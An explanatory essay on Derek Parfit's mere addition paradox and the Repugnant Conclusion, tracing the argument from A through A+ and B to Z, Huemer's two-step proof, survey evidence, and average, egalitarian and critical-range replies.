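# The Mere Addition Paradox: Parfit's Argument from A through A+ and B to Z

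## The paradox of A, A+ and B

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. One of its main questions is whether a larger population whose members are all worse off could be better than a smaller one. Most people are inclined to say no, at least if the smaller population is already large. The British philosopher Derek Parfit devised an argument, which he called the mere addition paradox, that makes this answer hard to maintain. It consists of three judgements about imagined populations that each seem right on their own but cannot all be true.

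The worry behind the paradox goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, he noticed that a utilitarian should want a population to grow past the size at which average happiness peaks, up to the size at which total happiness peaks. Parfit first presented the paradox in a 1982 article, *Future generations*, as he confirmed in a later reply to a critic, *Acts and Outcomes* (1996). A longer version fills chapter 19 of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to an endnote there, the first part of the chapter repeats an earlier paper, presumably the 1982 article, and the second part is new. His essay *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986) summarizes the book's discussion in its first half and adds another paradox in its second. The essay is the easiest version to follow, but it omits some of the book's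 definitions and replies. Parfit later called the book's version "flawed" because of something he had said there about inequality.

### Blocks, levels and totals

Parfit draws each population as a block whose width shows the number of people and whose height shows their quality of life. Of his first two blocks, A and B, B has twice as many people, all somewhat worse off than anyone in A. Perhaps the housing is worse, the schools are overcrowded and there is less unspoilt countryside. Within each block everyone is equally well off, and everyone in both has a life well worth living.

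A life worth living is one that is good for the person who lives it. On a numerical scale such a life sits above zero, and a life below zero is worse than nothing for the person who has it. Some figures (not Parfit's) make the argument easier to check. They cover A and B and also two outcomes that come in between, A+ and Divided B:

| Outcome | People and welfare level | Total welfare, in billions | Average |
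|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 60 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Divided B | two separate groups of 10 billion at 85 | 1,700 | 85 |
| B | 20 billion at 85 | 1,700 | 85 |

Parfit doubts that such precise differences in quality of life exist. His argument needs only that some people can be worse off than others, to a greater or lesser degree, in ways that matter morally. He uses "better" and "worse" to compare outcomes, not to judge anyone's conduct. An earthquake that kills thousands makes the outcome worse even though nobody has done wrong. Parfit asks whether B would be worse than A in this sense, all things considered.

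Two simple principles rank A and B in opposite orders. According to the Average Principle, other things equal, the outcome with the higher average welfare is better, so A, with an average of 100, is better than B, with 85. According to the Total Principle, other things equal, the outcome with the greater total welfare is better, so B, with a total of 1,700, is better than A, with 1,000. B's total is greater because it has twice as many lives, each more than half as good as a life in A. Parfit compares B to two bottles of milk that are each more than half full, which together hold more than one full bottle.

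The trouble with the Total Principle is that it also ranks A below some much larger populations whose members are far worse off than those in B. Lives at level 1 are barely worth living, but more than a trillion of them would have a greater total than A. Parfit calls such a population Z, and imagines that its members' lives contain nothing bad, and nothing good except "muzak and potatoes". The Total Principle therefore implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Like most people, Parfit finds this very hard to accept.

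The paradox shows that giving up the Total Principle is not enough to keep the belief that B is worse than A. None of the steps below assumes that a greater total makes an outcome better, or even that adding happy people does.

### From A to B by way of A+

A+ contains ten billion people with excellent lives, just like the group in A, and another ten billion people at level 60. Parfit places the example in a century before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In A+ the better-off group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa, the worse-off group lives in the Americas, and neither knows that the other exists. In A the Americas are empty, perhaps because the Bering Straits opened before anyone had walked across.

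This is mere addition, which Parfit defines by three conditions: the extra people have lives worth living, they affect no one else, and their existence involves no social injustice. Parfit separates the two groups by an ocean to secure the second and third conditions. If the groups shared a society and the rich could help the poor but did not, A+ might be worse than A for that reason alone.

Is A+ worse than A? Parfit is careful not to ask whether it is better. Someone who sees no value in extra lives as such will deny that A+ is better, and can still agree that it isn't worse. To hold that it is worse, one has to hold that it would have been better if the people in the Americas had never existed, although their lives are well worth living and their existence is bad for nobody. Why, Parfit asks, would they be "such a blot on the Universe"? (One might answer that they lower the average, or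 that their being worse off is a bad inequality; he rejects both answers.)

A reader might object that he has no view about whether strangers should have existed. Parfit replies with an outcome he calls A + Hell, in which the extra people are innocent and have lives much worse than nothing. They would kill themselves if their torturers let them. Everyone agrees that A + Hell is worse than A and that it would have been better if these people had never lived. So we do compare a population with the same population plus extra people, which makes it hard to claim that we can't judge whether A+ is worse than A. The example doesn't prove that every such pair can be ranked, but it doesn't need to, because anyone who thinks that A+ and A cannot be ranked must also accept that A+ is not worse.

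Now suppose that the environment changes, perhaps over a couple of centuries, and A+ turns into Divided B. Life in the Americas improves from 60 to 85 and life in the Old World declines from 100 to 85. The groups are still apart, and no one has redistributed anything. This comparison is more familiar because both outcomes have the same number of people, so our ordinary moral principles apply. Each of the ten billion worse-off people gains 25 and each of the ten billion better-off people loses 15, for a net gain of 100 billion units. Divided B has a higher total and a higher average than A+. The gap of 40 between the groups is gone, and the worst-off people are at 85 instead of 60.

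Later writers have turned this equalizing step into a general principle called non-anti-egalitarianism, which holds that a perfectly equal population with higher total and average welfare is better than an unequal population of the same size. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, credits the principle to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Carlson (1998), in *Mere addition and the two trilemmas of population ethics*, says Ng was also the first to state explicitly the three-way choice that Parfit's paradox leaves.

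Some people think that equality has value only within a society, so it might matter that the two groups cannot communicate. Parfit answers with two people, Rich and Poor, who live in societies that have no contact. With the figures above, I can either keep Rich from falling from 100 to 85 or raise Poor from 60 to 85. Most people would think it better to help Poor, partly because he gains more and partly because the two then end up level, even though they will never hear of each other. The example is persuasive about equality. Anyone who is not persuaded must still account for the larger benefits, which, as Parfit points out, favour Divided B on any plausible principle of beneficence. To reject this conclusion, one would have to say that a loss of 15 at the top matters more than a gain of 25 for equally many people at the bottom. Parfit calls this the Elitist View and expects few people to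 accept it.

The last step is the smallest. Someone crosses the Atlantic, the two groups become one, and Divided B becomes B. Parfit takes it as obvious that these are equally good. Robert Adams disagreed, as Grover reports in *Mere addition and the best of all possible worlds*: he thought it more plausible to say only that neither is worse than the other, because B could come about from Divided B only if one isolated group died out while the other doubled. If so, the argument reaches Divided B and not B. That seems a minor escape. Divided B also has twice as many people as A, all of them worse off, and anybody who thinks B worse than A for that reason should think the same of Divided B. (And in the 1986 version nobody dies out, since people simply sail across.)

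Parfit also gives a version without the ocean, for readers who distrust that part of the example. Both groups live in one society, and the people in one of them are worse off because they are deaf and no cure exists, not because of any injustice. It is hard to say that it would have been better if these deaf people had never existed, given that their lives are worth living, they are no burden on anyone and no one else would have existed in their place. If a cure then became possible, at some lesser loss to the people who can hear, it would be just as hard to deny that curing the deaf people would make the outcome better. The judgements about A+ are the same as before, so they do not seem to depend on the groups being geographically separated.

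### The contradiction

Three beliefs are now on the table:

1. B is worse than A.
2. A+ is not worse than A.
3. B is better than A+.

These beliefs conflict. If B is worse than A, then A is better than B, and by the third belief, B is better than A+. "Better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y, and Y is better than W, then X is better than W. So A is better than A+, which contradicts the second belief, that A+ is not worse than A. Heights work the same way. If Carl is taller than Anna but not taller than Ben, then Anna cannot be taller than Ben.

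The proof relies only on the transitivity of "better than", which the philosopher Larry Temkin later questioned. It doesn't require "not worse than" to be transitive, and Parfit checks this because he thinks that relation isn't transitive. Two outcomes can be only roughly comparable, so that neither is worse than the other even though they aren't exactly equal in value. Parfit credits Ronald Dworkin and Amartya Sen with the point and admits that he and many others had overlooked it for more than ten years, which suggests that some form of the argument was circulating well before 1982.

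For the same reason, the conclusion is weaker than people often take it to be. If we keep the beliefs about A+, it follows only that B is *not worse* than A, which doesn't make B better or even as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does conclude that "B is better than A", but only by adding the assumption that all populations are fully comparable. Parfit was not always careful about this distinction. In his 1996 summary he writes that we are "forced to conclude" that it would be better if there were twice as many people, all worse off, but several pages later he agrees that his argument cannot show B to be better than A. Whether repeating the steps leads from B to Z depends on whether each step shows that the new population is better or only that it is not worse.

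Most people reject even this weak conclusion, and they cannot treat the clash as an ordinary conflict of values. A person who cares about both equality and total welfare will face cases in which more of one means less of the other, and she can weigh them and reach a verdict without inconsistency. The three beliefs here, however, are already verdicts reached after weighing all the relevant values.

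### Is the argument a trick?

It is natural to suspect that Parfit hides a harm to the original ten billion people by spreading it over two steps. When we compare A with A+, we are told that adding the extra people is bad for no one. But by B, the original people have gone from 100 to 85, so on this view the addition was bad for them after all.

Parfit replies with a version of the argument in which no outcome actually changes into another. Let A+ be the way the world was in some past century, say the ninth, let A be a way it might have been, and suppose that A+ never turned into B. We can then ask whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never lived, and whether a change from A+ to B would have been for the better. It is hard to avoid answering no to the first question and yes to the second, and the proof needs only those two answers. In this version, nobody adds a group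 to an earlier one, and the people at 100 stay at 100. This seems to me a complete answer to the charge of trickery, since the judgements always compared outcomes, and the order in which one reads about the outcomes doesn't affect whether the judgements are true.

A subtler objection, which Parfit attributes to Michael Tooley and Michael Woodford among others, is that A+ is worse than A if it could have changed into B, but not otherwise. This kind of dependence on the available options is quite plausible for choices. Parfit gives an example that he had already used in 1982. Suppose you can save a stranger's arm at great cost to yourself, or do nothing. Doing nothing is permissible, and saving the arm is admirable. Now add the option of saving both the stranger's arms at the same cost. Saving only one becomes perverse and wrong, while doing nothing is still permissible, so the new option has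 reversed the order of the two old ones. But no one chose the state of the world in the ninth century. It is hard to see how the existence of the people in the Americas could become regrettable because the environment might have changed but did not.

Logic alone cannot resolve the paradox, because any two of the three beliefs imply that the third is false. If A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then A+ must be worse than A. If A+ is not worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B cannot be worse than A. And if B is worse than A, and A+ is not, then B cannot be better than A+. All three inferences are valid, so the conflict shows only that at least one of the beliefs is false, not which one.

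Parfit allows a person to decide that, of the three beliefs, the one about A+ is the least difficult to give up. But she must then be able to compare A and A+ without considering B, and believe that it was bad in itself that the extra people ever lived. If she can't, she still faces the paradox. In 1996 he was still "strongly drawn" to the view that B is worse than A, and still thought the two beliefs about A+ were the hardest to deny.

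## How the argument reaches Z

The step from A to B does not depend on how well off the people in A are, so we can repeat it from B. B+ consists of B's twenty billion people at level 85 and another twenty billion at level 51, who live far away and affect no one. If the environment then changes until all forty billion live at level 72, the result is C. The worse-off half gain 21 each and the better-off half lose 13, so C has a higher total and a higher average than B+, and no inequality. If B+ is not worse than B, then C is not worse than B either.

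D follows from C in the same way. In both rounds so far the population has doubled and the level has dropped by about 15 per cent. Twenty-eight rounds at that rate turn ten billion people at level 100 into about 2.7 quintillion people at level 1, which is Z.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) points out that anyone who thinks that extra lives worth living make an outcome better will say that A+ is better than A, B is better than A+, B+ is better than B, and so on. Since "better than" is transitive, they must conclude that Z is better than A. The paradox uses only the weaker belief that A+ is not worse than A, which isn't enough to establish that conclusion.

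### Why "not worse than" does not chain

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) gives an example in which being a fairly successful writer would not be worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor would not be worse for you than being a slightly more successful writer. If "not worse than" were transitive, being the fairly successful writer would not be worse than being the slightly more successful one, but it plainly would be.

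Parfit calls the two careers imprecisely equal. Neither is better, and a slight improvement to one need not make it better than the other, whereas it would if they were exactly equal. He thinks that even someone who knew all the facts would find no exact truth about how much better five minutes of ecstasy is than ten hours of amusement. Such things can still be compared. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, so it makes sense to ask whether he or Einstein was the greater genius.

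In 1984 Parfit had made the same point about a literary prize, under the name "rough comparability". The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but neither poet is better or worse than the Novelist. He then imagined an Improved A+, in which the extra people are somewhat better off. It is better than A+, but both may be neither better nor worse than A. So we can consistently say that B is not worse than A and C is not worse than B, but C is worse than A. Parfit concluded that we are "not yet forced" to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, or even the weaker claim that Z is not worse than A.

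The examples show that the inference is invalid. They don't show that populations are related in this way, and the analogy is imperfect because the doctor differs in kind from both writers, while B lies between A and C. But the burden of proof is on whoever argues for Z, and repeating the first argument doesn't meet it.

### One large addition

She can use the same premises another way, by adding all the extra people at once. The argument then has only one "not worse than" link. If A+ is not worse than A, then nothing better than A+ is worse than A, and this remains true however many improvements we make. The problem arises only when a second addition introduces another such link.

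Adding 990 billion people at level 1 to A's ten billion people at level 100 gives a new, much larger A+. Equalizing everyone at level 2 then gives Z. The total rises from 1,990 billion to 2,000 billion, the average rises from 1.99 to 2, and the inequality disappears. By non-anti-egalitarianism, Z is better than A+. If A+ is not worse than A, then Z is not worse than A, and imprecise equality cannot block this inference. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel, 2015) opens with a similar case but starts from the stronger premise that A+ is at least as good as A, which implies that Z is better than A.

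His "Weak Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that, for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of mediocre lives would not be worse. This is weaker than the conclusion Parfit feared, but it is still hard to accept, because most people who recoil from Z think it is much worse than A. Parfit says that we cannot be forced even to this weaker claim, but that is true only of the argument by repeated doubling.

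The drawback is that the equalizing step is far more demanding than the change from A+ to B. In that change, as many people gained as lost, and each person who gained did so by more than any of the others lost. Here, for each person who falls from 100 to 2, ninety-nine people rise from 1 to 2. Non-anti-egalitarianism covers both changes, but one could accept the first and reject the second without being an elitist, on the ground that tiny benefits to many people do not make up for an enormous loss to one.

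### From New A to Omega 100

Parfit's later versions meet this worry by breaking the equalizing into many changes, each between groups of the same size. In the second version in the 1984 chapter, he starts from an A+ in which even the worse-off of two groups has an extremely high quality of life. In New A these twenty billion people all live better than anyone in A+, and very many other groups live in distant solar systems, with lives that are worth living but poor. (To be safe, Parfit puts them just above what he calls the Bad Level, for readers who think that some lives are so deprived that it is bad in itself if anyone lives them, even though they are worth living.)

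After that, nobody is added. In New B, the better-off groups lose a little and an equal number of worse-off people gain several times as much. New C repeats the change with larger numbers, and so on down to New Z, where an enormous population lives not much above the Bad Level. Each change is an improvement, so New Z is better than New A. Parfit also argues that New A is better than A+, which makes New Z better than A+. A reader who grants only that New A is not worse than A+ must still accept that New Z is not worse than A+.

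Parfit's third version puts the groups at different times instead of in different places. Ten billion people are alive at any one time. In the A+-Future, history lasts for two thousand more excellent years and ends when the Sun becomes much hotter. In the A-Future, those two thousand years go even better, and people dig deep caves before the heat arrives. Their descendants live underground for many thousands of years, just above the Bad Level. Parfit finds it absurd to claim that it would have been better if nobody had dug the caves and everyone who ever lived had been worse off. He thinks the argument is stronger in this form, partly because no one is worse off than any of her contemporaries and partly because the question is now also about how people should act. If the A-Future is worse, the survivors in the caves have a moral reason not to have children. The argument then moves through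 a series of possible futures to a Z-Future. At each step, the quality of life is a little lower in the early centuries and much higher in an equally long later period.

The second paradox in the 1986 essay keeps the benefit to the original people but changes the lives of the newcomers. Parfit imagines that in A+ humans have colonized one planet near a distant star, and in Alpha they have colonized thousands. Both groups in A+ are better off in Alpha, at level 105, and very many other groups live at level 45. The better-off people cannot help the others because travel across the galaxy is too difficult.

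The reason to think Alpha better than A+ is that everyone who would have lived in A+ is better off in Alpha, and everyone else in Alpha has a life worth living. The obvious objection is about inequality. Parfit answers that although the gap between the groups is slightly wider in Alpha, the proportions are much better. In A+ half the people are worse off than the other half, while in Alpha almost everyone is at the same level and the better-off are a fraction of one per cent. This way of measuring inequality may seem odd, since it treats inequality as less bad when more people are in the worse-off group. Parfit adds in a note that even if the inequality in Alpha is worse, it is hard to believe that this matters more than the fact that everyone in A+ would be worse off than in Alpha.

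Another objection is that the worst-off people in Alpha are worse off than the worst-off in A+. Parfit replies that the worst-off group could be better off either because its members had better lives or because they had never existed, leaving some other group as the worst-off. He argues that only the first has any moral merit. If the second counted too, the ideal future might be one in which nobody outside the best-off country (Parfit suggests Norway) had children.

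The move from Alpha to Beta is the equalizing step again. The best-off group loses a little, and an equally large group from level 45 gains a great deal. If both groups ended at 100, each person in the first would lose 5 and each person in the second would gain 55. Gamma improves on Beta in the same way, and the sequence continues down to Omega. The move from Omega to Alpha 2 repeats the move from A+ to Alpha, benefiting everyone who already exists and adding a great many people at a lower level. Similar rounds lead to Omega 2, Omega 3 and finally Omega 100, where all the lives are barely worth living. If every step is an improvement, Omega 100 is the best of these outcomes.

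The argument takes a hundred rounds so that a person who thinks it bad to add poor lives has no reason to refuse at the start. She can refuse New A at once, because its extra lives are poor from the beginning. She has no such reason to refuse extra lives at level 45, and by the time the added lives are poor enough for her to object, the excellent lives will have disappeared many rounds earlier.

Parfit denies in a note that his argument is like a sorites argument, though both take a long series of small steps to a conclusion that may seem absurd. A sorites might argue that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that is not a heap, so a heap must remain even after we have removed every grain. Such an argument relies on steps that supposedly make no difference, whereas Parfit claims that Alpha is better than A+, Beta is better than Alpha, and so on. His argument would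 be similar to a sorites if it claimed only that each is not worse than the one before. This is a good reply for the argument from Alpha to Omega 100, and it also explains why the simple repetition from A to Z, with its "not worse than" links, was a weaker argument. However, Parfit wrote in 2016 that we should be suspicious of arguments that lead us to ignore the combined effects of very many small differences. He was criticizing a cruder argument, which just assumes that enough extra people can make up for any slight loss of quality, but a reader could have the same suspicion about a hundred rounds of Alphas and Omegas.

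### A proof in two steps

The philosopher Michael Huemer removes the long series. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, needs only two comparisons:

| Outcome | People and welfare level | Total welfare, in millions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 | 3 |

Huemer gets from A to A+ by what he calls benign addition, in which everyone in A gains something and the new people have lives worth living. His first axiom is that benign addition always makes an outcome better, so A+ is better than A. Z is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism, and therefore better than A by transitivity. Huemer acknowledges that Yew-Kwang Ng used non-anti-egalitarianism in a very similar argument in 1989.

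Huemer supports the first axiom by appealing to what the people themselves would prefer. Everyone in A would rather have the extra point, and each of the 99 million newcomers would rather live at level 1 than not at all. If we exclude the newcomers' interests on the ground that they do not exist in A, only the original million are left to consider, and A+ is better for them.

Huemer chose benign addition partly to avoid Parfit's point about imprecise equality, but it doesn't always avoid it. If A+ and A are only imprecisely equal when the original people gain nothing, a gain of one point might be too slight to make A+ better, as with the improvement in Parfit's Improved A+. But the gain can be any size. In a version that Parfit gives in 2016, the original people rise from 100 to 200, a million times as many others live at level 1, and everyone then moves to level 2. Someone who appeals to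 imprecision has to say that even doubling the welfare of everyone in A would not be enough to make the outcome better. Parfit accepts that the benign addition makes things better, and instead resists the equalizing step because it destroys the best things in life.

It is easy to work out how many people we must add. Let the original population be N people, who live at level *h* after their gain. Add *m* people at level *e*, and equalize everyone at a slightly higher level *z*. Non-anti-egalitarianism applies only if this raises the total, so (N + *m*)*z* must be greater than N*h* + *me*. Rearranging gives

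*m* > N(*h* − *z*) / (*z* − *e*).

With Huemer's levels of 101, 1 and 3, any number of newcomers above 49 million is enough, and he uses 99 million. To end at level 0.1 with newcomers who start at 0.05, we need more than 2,018 of them for each original person. The number needed is finite for any final level above zero, so the argument works however poor the final lives are, as long as they are worth living.

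We can also make the original people's gain and the newcomers' level as small as we like. Then Z is better than A even if its total is only slightly greater. As Huemer notes, this suggests that we should accept the Total Principle itself, although none of his axioms is about the value of a greater total when the numbers of people differ.

### The case for accepting the conclusion

Huemer thinks that we should accept that Z is better than A. He grants that it is sometimes reasonable to reject an argument without knowing what is wrong with it, as most of us do with Zeno's argument that nothing moves. But he thinks an intuition deserves less trust if it conflicts with several others and we can explain how we might have formed it by mistake. He offers several such explanations for the intuition against Z.

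When we compare A and Z, we may be imagining life in each and asking where we would rather live. If so, we ignore how many other people get to live, and whether that number matters is the point in dispute. We are also bad at judging large numbers. A billion years of some pleasure sounds hardly more attractive than a million. And we underestimate how much small quantities add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if we could fold it in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.

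Finally, we may misjudge the lives in Z. It is hard to imagine a life that is only just good, and we might picture one that is slightly bad instead. Huemer cites Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher who also accepts the conclusion and suggests that even privileged people in rich societies typically have lives that are barely worth living. If so, Z would be much like the world we know. Tännsjö also proposes a fairer way to consult our preferences, which is to compare the certainty of living in Z with a small chance of living in A and a large chance of ceasing to exist.

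Parfit agrees that our trouble with large numbers explains some mistakes, such as people's failure to see what natural selection can do in millions of years. But he says we don't have to imagine a huge population to understand the belief that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones. He is right, but this doesn't answer Huemer, who says that a mind that is bad at adding up small values would form that belief whether or not it was true. Still, Huemer has shown only a possible source of error, and the intuition might survive a better grasp of the numbers.

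### Survey evidence

There is some evidence about how people without philosophical training judge these cases. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested mere addition with 482 American participants online, about half of whom compared happy populations. One civilization had 1,000 people at level 100. The other had 1,000 at that level and another 1,000 at level 10, 50 or 90, who lived so far away that the groups would never meet. Participants rated the pair from 1 (the smaller civilization is much better) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (the larger is much better). The researchers asked some to follow their first reaction and others to reflect:

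| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Mean rating, first reaction | Mean rating, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |

When the extra people were much less happy than the others, participants tended to think that A+ was worse than A, which is what Parfit found hard to believe. But the same participants said, when asked in general terms, that it is good for new happy people to exist even if they are less happy than the average (a mean of 4.85, where 4 was neutral). Those who compared unhappy populations tended to prefer a population at level −100 with 1,000 extra people at −90 over the same population without them. A way of judging that recommends more misery because it improves the average is hard to trust. The questions also described two separate civilizations without saying that the happiest people were the same in both, and the scale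 didn't let participants answer that neither was better but the two weren't exactly equal.

Another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, with 461 participants, tested how people weigh quality of life against population size. Participants preferred 100,000 people at level 90 to 1,000 people at level 100, but they did not prefer 100,000 people at level 50. This suggests that many people would not think B worse than A if the loss of quality were small and the gain in numbers large. Raising the population at level 50 from 100,000 to a billion barely changed the answers: the mean rose from 2.71 to 2.91 among participants who answered by first reaction, and from 3.28 to 3.55 among those who reflected. Huemer would expect this result if people cannot feel the difference between large numbers, but the result would be the same if they believed that no number of people at level 50 could be enough.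 The study also did not include lives as poor as those in Z.

Of the 622 people the researchers recruited, 159 misunderstood level 0, which the instructions had described as neither good nor bad, and 96 of these thought it meant extreme unhappiness. This bears directly on Huemer's worry about lives near zero. The researchers excluded all 159, though including them did not change the pattern. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises the research but warns that framing effects remain difficult to avoid in such surveys.

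Specialists have become less resistant to the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Ng, Tännsjö and John Broome, signed a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al.). They agree that a theory of population ethics can imply the conclusion and still be adequate. They also agree that we should not doubt that ethics makes sense just because many plausible principles lead to the conclusion, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. The statement does not endorse the conclusion, and the signatories have different reasons for agreeing on these points. Some distrust the intuition against Z, some think no realistic choice will ever involve such a population, and some doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough to give the conclusion a definite meaning.

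Zuber and colleagues also quote a 2017 paper in which Parfit called some of his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a "mistake", because we cannot reject strong arguments merely by saying that their conclusions are implausible. They concede that he might never have agreed with their statement.

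## Does adding people make the outcome worse?

The argument for Z starts by adding people whose lives are worth living. We can block this step by claiming that the addition makes the outcome worse, but then we must say the same about benign additions, in which the existing people also become better off. In Huemer's example, the welfare of a million people rises from 100 to 101, and 99 million people are added at level 1. If this change is an improvement, we can still get from A to Z in two steps, even if Parfit's A+ is worse than A.

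### A lower average

A+ has a lower average than A, 80 instead of 100, so it is worse according to the Average Principle. The outcome of Huemer's benign addition is also worse, because the average falls from 100 to 2. The principle would stop both arguments, but Parfit finds its other implications absurd. Suppose that Adam and Eve have wonderful lives. According to the Average Principle, it would be worse if a billion billion other people also lived, all of them almost as well off, even if this took nothing away from Adam and Eve. Whether it is good to have a child would also depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because if their lives were very good, a new child is more likely to lower the average of all the lives ever lived. Parfit objects that Egyptology can have no bearing on whether to have children.

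If we leave out past lives and count only people who live after we act, killing everyone except the best-off would raise the average. Counting everyone who is alive now or will live later avoids this result, because the victims' shortened lives count too. Parfit objects to this version by comparing two possible futures. In one, people in every nation have lives well worth living and the French are the best off. In the other, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, French scientists produce just enough antidote for France, and all other nations die out. The French are then slightly worse off, partly because they can no longer import foreign art or technology. The average is still higher, because billions of people with good but less excellent lives never exist.

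The other nations in this example are a benign addition, because their people have good lives and their existence makes the French better off. So to answer Huemer, a defender of the Average Principle has to say that such an addition can make the outcome worse, which is the verdict Parfit finds absurd here.

The Average Principle has an implication that is even harder to accept in a world where a few tyrants make everyone else's life much worse than nothing. The tyrants truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. If a million people live at −100, a child at −90 raises the average, so the principle implies that it is better to have the child. This objection seems decisive because it doesn't depend on any view about whether extra happy lives are good.

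### Inequality

Unlike A, A+ is also unequal. An egalitarian might argue that if the extra lives don't make A+ better in any way, and the inequality makes it worse in one way, A+ must be worse than A overall.

Parfit replied in 1984 that inequality is a bad feature of A+, but that not every way of avoiding it would be an improvement. He compared inequality to suffering. Most good lives contain some suffering, and there would be less of it if the people living them had never existed, but that wouldn't make the world better. It would be better only if they existed and suffered less. Similarly, it would be better if the extra people in A+ were as well off as everyone else, but not if they had never lived. Their existence harms nobody, and there is no injustice between the two groups.

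Parfit later took back part of this, writing in a note to his 1996 reply that it was a mistake to let the origin of the inequality in A+ affect how bad it is. (Temkin has defended a related idea, that how much an outcome's inequality matters can depend on what we compare the outcome with.) Without the claim about origin, the egalitarian's argument is stronger than Parfit allowed in the book, at least against readers who see no value in extra lives and so cannot say that the good in those lives makes up for the inequality. These readers can still reply that nobody is worse off because of the inequality, and ask why it should then matter enough to make the extra people's existence regrettable.

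Another egalitarian principle, Maximin, ranks outcomes by how well off their worst-off people are. It ranks A above A+, because the worst-off people are at 100 in A and at 60 in A+. Parfit answers, as he does about Alpha, that it is no improvement if the worst-off group is better off only because some people never exist. Raising the worst-off level always means that more people are above the lower of the two levels if the same number of people exist in both outcomes, but not always if the numbers differ. In this case, nobody in A has risen from 60. Parfit also changes the French example so that the survivors are much worse off than they would have been, but still better off than the worst-off nation would have been. Maximin implies that it would be better if all the other nations died out, although this benefits no one.

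Maximin also rules out Huemer's benign addition, which leaves the worst-off people at 1. A more moderate egalitarian could reject it too, since the original people gain so little. But she would have to say it is better if a million people are worse off and 99 million others, all with lives worth living, never exist. In 1996 Parfit asked how such an outcome could fail to be worse. Robert Adams and Temkin objected that he was relying on losses to particular people, which he elsewhere says we should ignore. He agreed that his argument cannot essentially depend on such losses, but he still thought it exceptionally difficult to deny that the outcome is worse.

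### Critical levels and ranges

Perhaps adding people makes the outcome worse only if their lives are poor enough. On this view, adding a person makes the outcome better only if their welfare exceeds a critical level, which is above zero. If the critical level is 5, adding a person at 60 raises the value of the outcome by 55, and adding a person at 1 lowers it by 4.

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson replaced the single level with a range, to develop Parfit's suggestion that A+ might be neither worse than A nor at least as good. For any level *c*, we subtract *c* from each person's welfare and add up the results. X is at least as good as Y if and only if

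Σ(*x* − *c*) ≥ Σ(*y* − *c*) for every *c* in the range,

where *x* and *y* are the welfare levels of the people in X and Y. If X has the greater sum for some levels and Y for others, neither is better and they are not equally good.

Nebel applies this to a version of the paradox in which each unit is ten billion people. With 199 extra units in A+, the sums are:

| Outcome | *c* = 0 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 5 |
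|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 unit at 100 | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| A+: 1 unit at 100 and 199 units at 1 | 299 | −301 | −701 |
| Z: 200 units at 2 | 400 | −200 | −600 |
| A with 1 extra unit at −1 | 99 | 93 | 89 |

The difference between any two sums changes at a steady rate as *c* rises, so we only have to check the two ends of a range. With a range from 0 to 5, A+ and Z both have greater sums than A when *c* is 0 and smaller sums when *c* is 5, so each is neither better nor worse than A. Z still has a greater sum than A+ at every level in the range, so the equalizing step is still an improvement. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but still implies the weaker claim that Z is no worse than A.

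With a range from 3 to 5, A+ and Z are both worse than A. But adding ten billion people at −1, whose lives are worse than nothing, gives a sum of 93 or 89 (last row), while adding nearly two trillion people at level 1 gives −301 or −701. So it is better to add the miserable people than the happy ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Sadistic Conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2022) shows that the Average Principle has the same implication, using an example that starts with ten people at level 10. Adding a hundred people at level 1 lowers their average to about 1.8, but adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9.

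Starting the range at 0 only partly avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding the miserable people is then neither better nor worse than adding the happy ones.

Both ranges also block the argument from benign addition. For the larger A+ to be better than A with a range up to 5, the original people would have to gain more than 796 points each. Even with a gain that large, the argument could not reach Z. Any population in which everyone lives below 5 has a negative sum at *c* = 5, while A's sum is 95, so no series of benign additions and equalizing steps can make such a population better than A.

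But neither range preserves the belief that B is worse than A. The extra people in Parfit's original A+ are at 60, far above the critical levels, so A+ is better than A, and B is better still. The view stops the argument only near Z. To stop it at the first step, the critical level would have to be above 60. Sakamoto points out a problem with high critical levels. If the level were 61, one person at 61 would be better than a billion people at 60, because a life at the critical level adds no value and each life below it subtracts some.

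John Broome was first attracted to the idea of a neutral range but came to think it ad hoc. He contrasts it with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must choose between fighting in the war and staying with his mother. Neither option seems better, because patriotism and love for one's family are very different values. Comparing A with A+ involves no such conflict between values. Whatever value people have, A+ contains more of it, so a difference in numbers alone should not make the two outcomes incomparable.

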